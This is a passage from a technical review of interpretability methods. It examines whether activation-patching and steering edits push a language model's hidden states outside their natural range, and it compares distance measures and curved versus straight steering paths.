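| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

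The shift turns both B states into A, as intended. For the first one, u₁ receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and stays at 0, and u₂ receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The whole score comes from u₃, which receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. This unit is inactive on all four natural states, but becomes active here because the shift lowers the fourth number to −0.5, a value that no natural state has.

The second B state crosses the boundary through u₁, which is also active for a natural A state, so there is no hidden pathway. But the edit still relies on a value left over from class B. The unit receives 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, and it would stay at 0 without the 0.25 from the fourth number, which is 0 in both natural A states.

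To check whether the departure from natural states caused the flip, Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The third unit then becomes inactive and the network no longer chooses A, which they take as confirmation. However, both shifted states land on the average of the two A states, which scores 0, so any edit that landed there would fail the check, whatever its mechanism. No other mixture of the two A states scores 0, so the result depends on the shifted states happening to land on that exact point. The example does show that a hidden pathway can flip a decision. It also shows that an average of natural states can behave unlike any of them, which is also a concern for mean ablation.

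### Effects that appear only in other contexts

An edit may seem to work in one sentence and cause trouble in another. To illustrate this, Grant and colleagues add a second layer that chooses between three classes:

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, B = 0.25, C = u₃ + c − 1

The number c comes from the context. In the first shifted state, A and B are both 0.25 and C is c − 0.5, with ties going to A. The edit therefore seems successful as long as c is at most 0.75. Above that value the edited state gives C, but the four natural states give C only when c is above 1.25. When c is 1, for example, the edited state gives C and every natural state gives A or B. Similarly, a river edit at "bank" may work before "was" and fail before "is full of", so experimenters should test it with several endings.

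Another harmful case arises when two parts of a state normally cancel. If the output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄ and h₁ equals h₂ in every natural state, only h₃ and h₄ affect the output on natural inputs. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), which produces the source's output of −1 even though h₃ and h₄ haven't changed. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in real models.

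### Training an edit to stay close

One remedy is to penalise departures while training the subspace. For each edited state h′, Grant and colleagues average natural states that have the values the edit should produce. They call this average the counterfactual latent vector, h(CL), and add the following loss to that of DAS:

L(CL) = ½ ‖h′ − h(CL)‖² − ½ cos(h′, h(CL))

A weight sets how much this term counts. If an edit changes "bank" in "The savings bank was" to its river sense, the average could come from river sentences in which "bank" is also singular and in the same position. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama experiment, the original data contained few such matches, so the researchers generated one for every intervention. When the term had a small weight, the edited states moved closer to the natural ones and interchange accuracy did not fall.

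The more detailed results come from an artificial task with ten classes, in which two numbers determined the class and 16 others were noise. Training DAS on behaviour alone left a distance of 0.032 between edited and natural states along the two relevant dimensions, and accuracy was 0.997. Training on the new loss alone, applied only to the learned subspaces, reduced the distance to 0.007, and accuracy was 0.9988. The new loss also gave better results when the researchers trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another.

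Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the other group fell by 0.34 for each unit of distance, and distance explained 73% of the variance. At that slope, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. The runs used three different combinations of losses, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the relation.

The loss reduces all departures rather than targeting the harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) raises this objection, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge the limit. Their ReLU example also suggests that a loss pulling states toward an average could pull them toward a point that the network doesn't assign to the class.

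### Six measures of departure

Let h be the original state, h′ the edited one, and h₁ to h_N natural states at the same word and layer. The natural states have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

- Length ratio: ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖
- Cosine to the original: cos(h, h′)
- Relative size of the change: ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖
- Distance to the nearest natural state: min over i of ‖h′ − hᵢ‖
- Mahalanobis distance: √[(h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)]
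- Earth mover's distance: the smallest possible average of ‖h′ᵢ − hⱼ‖ when each edited state is paired with a different natural one

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where natural states vary more. The earth mover's distance compares two whole sets of states.

These measures can disagree about the same edit. Suppose the first number in a state varies evenly from 5 to 15 with the topic, and the second is 1 for the river sense and −1 for the financial sense, with both senses equally common. If the original state is (10, 1), setting the sense to its midpoint gives (10, 0), which no natural state resembles. Changing only the topic instead gives (12, 1), which is a natural state.

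| Measure | Unnatural edit (10, 0) | Natural edit (12, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Length ratio | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Cosine to the original | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Relative size of the change | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 1 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 1.2 |

Three of the five measures favour the unnatural edit. The first three rows only compare the edited state with the original, so an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score and a large but natural change scores badly. The Mahalanobis distance is 0 because (10, 0) is the average of all the natural states. This distance treats those states as a single cloud and does not account for the gap between the two senses. Computing it separately for each sense would help.

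A check that inverts the covariance matrix of 768-number states needs more than 768 sentences, far more than CoarseWSD-20 has for the river sense of "bank". Reducing the states to a few main directions before the check solves that problem, but the check then misses any departure outside those directions.

Thresholds for the Mahalanobis distance depend on the number of dimensions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, by default flags patched activations with a distance above 2. In one dimension, about 5% of natural values exceed this limit if they follow a bell curve. In 768 dimensions, a typical natural state has a distance of about 28, so nearly all natural states would exceed it. The library then labels a flagged activation harmful if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, and harmless otherwise. This rule would label most successful edits that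 are flagged as harmful, and it would miss an edit whose side effects appear only in other sentences.

The distance to the nearest natural state correctly identifies the gap in the example, but in high dimensions even two natural states may be far apart, so the distance is meaningful only when compared with the same distance for held-out natural states. The comparison set should contain only natural states with the intended sense, because an edit that fails to move the state also leaves it close to natural states. The earth mover's distance needs a similar baseline between two natural sets, and it can be small despite rare failures. If 99 edited states match natural ones exactly and one is 10 units from its match, the distance is only 0.1.

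None of these measures shows whether later layers respond to the departure. Grant and colleagues propose a direct test. The experimenter fits a flat surface through the nearest natural states, takes the part of the edited state that lies off that surface, and adds it to many other natural states. If the outputs barely change, the departure is probably harmless, although it may still affect outputs in some untested context. They also suggest checking which ReLU units switch on only after the edit. GPT-2 uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so in that model one could look for neurons whose activations fall outside their natural range.

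### Reporting the figures

Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, report such figures in a compact form, for a network that plans round trips. They shifted some of its states at three strengths:

| Strength | Length ratio | Cosine | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.031 | 0.987 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 1.060 | 0.968 | 0.250 |
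| 10 | 1.156 | 0.896 | 0.495 |

Reporting all the strengths is useful because it shows how quickly the departure grows. But for a single state, any two of these numbers determine the third, and none of them compares the edited state with other natural states, so a reader can't tell whether a cosine of 0.968 is within this network's ordinary variation or far outside it.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited states in Gemma 3 with natural ones. Over 3,000 trials, the middle 90% of cosines between natural states at the same position ranged from 0.997 to 1.000, and length ratios ranged from 0.90 to 1.11. The edits had length ratios of 0.91 to 1.10 and cosines above 0.99, and the paper concludes that both are well within the natural range. The stated limit doesn't support this conclusion for the cosines, because a cosine just above 0.99 (an angle of about 8 degrees) would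 be well outside a range that starts at 0.997 (about 4 degrees).

The same paper includes a good control, which compares two neighbouring positions whose states were equally close to their clean versions before patching (cosine 0.999). Patching one recovered 24.3% of the effect and patching the other recovered −1.4%, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result.

### Straight paths through curved sets

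Natural states for an ordered category may lie along a curve. If the states for the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from the state of any day. The shorter path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths between states in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar tasks about months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's natural output probabilities. Then they moved states from one answer to another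 in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

Along the curve, probability passed from one day to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words together became more likely than any single answer. To quantify this, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output distribution p was from the nearest distribution q on the curve of natural outputs:

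distance = −log Σ √(p(y) q(y))

They also ran the test in reverse. They started from a path along the natural outputs, searched for states that produce it, and used R² to measure how closely those states followed the curve of natural states.

| Task | Output departure: curved path | Output departure: straight path | R²: states found from outputs | R²: straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
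| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight path's outputs departed from natural outputs 2.8 times as much as the curve's did. The reported figures are more likely sums over the steps than averages along the path, although the formula for the total defines an average. An average of 5.21 would mean that even the curve's outputs had almost no overlap with natural ones. Summing wouldn't affect the ratio.

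Some of this advantage is built in, because the curved path passes through the average state for every answer in between. The reverse test is better evidence because it starts from the outputs alone. But even in that test, layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. If the edited states were at the last token, as seems likely, few layers remained in which the arrangement of outputs could become different from the arrangement of states.

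In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with straight paths in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions roughly matched that distribution. The model's states for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a curve. Moving in a straight line from the state for 300 toward the state for 700 produced predictions with a mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

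But this model sometimes makes wide predictions without intervention. When the mean of the numbers in the list suddenly switched from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, while the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The straight path leaves the set of states with a spread of 100, but it may pass near states that the model reaches when it is uncertain, a possibility the steering comparison doesn't test.

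### Whether senses have a curve to follow

These methods require categories that have an order, as days of the week do. The senses of "bank" have no such order, since no sense lies between the river bank and the savings bank. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order in advance and used it to fit their curves. With only two averages, the simplest curve through them is a straight line. Sarfati and colleagues say that the probe for a mean of 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400, but they would not expect such continuity for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons.

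In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model long random walks between neighbouring words. Steering along a fitted surface then moved the model's prediction along one axis of the grid without changing its position on the other. So the order doesn't have to come from the words' usual meanings. Here it came from the grid, but a list of unrelated senses has no such order.

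Moving the average river state all the way to the average financial state gives the same result along a straight or curved path, because both paths have the same endpoints. Curvature matters for partial shifts, shifts that overshoot, and individual states that differ from their average. It may matter more for graded variables such as verb bias.

Sentences that leave the sense of "bank" open can supply natural intermediate states. Before using a half-strength shift or setting the sense to its midpoint, the experimenter can collect the states at "bank" after neutral openings such as "The old" and "Their new". If the edited states are much further from the neutral states than the neutral states are from one another, it is safer to remove the sense by patching in the state from a real neutral sentence.
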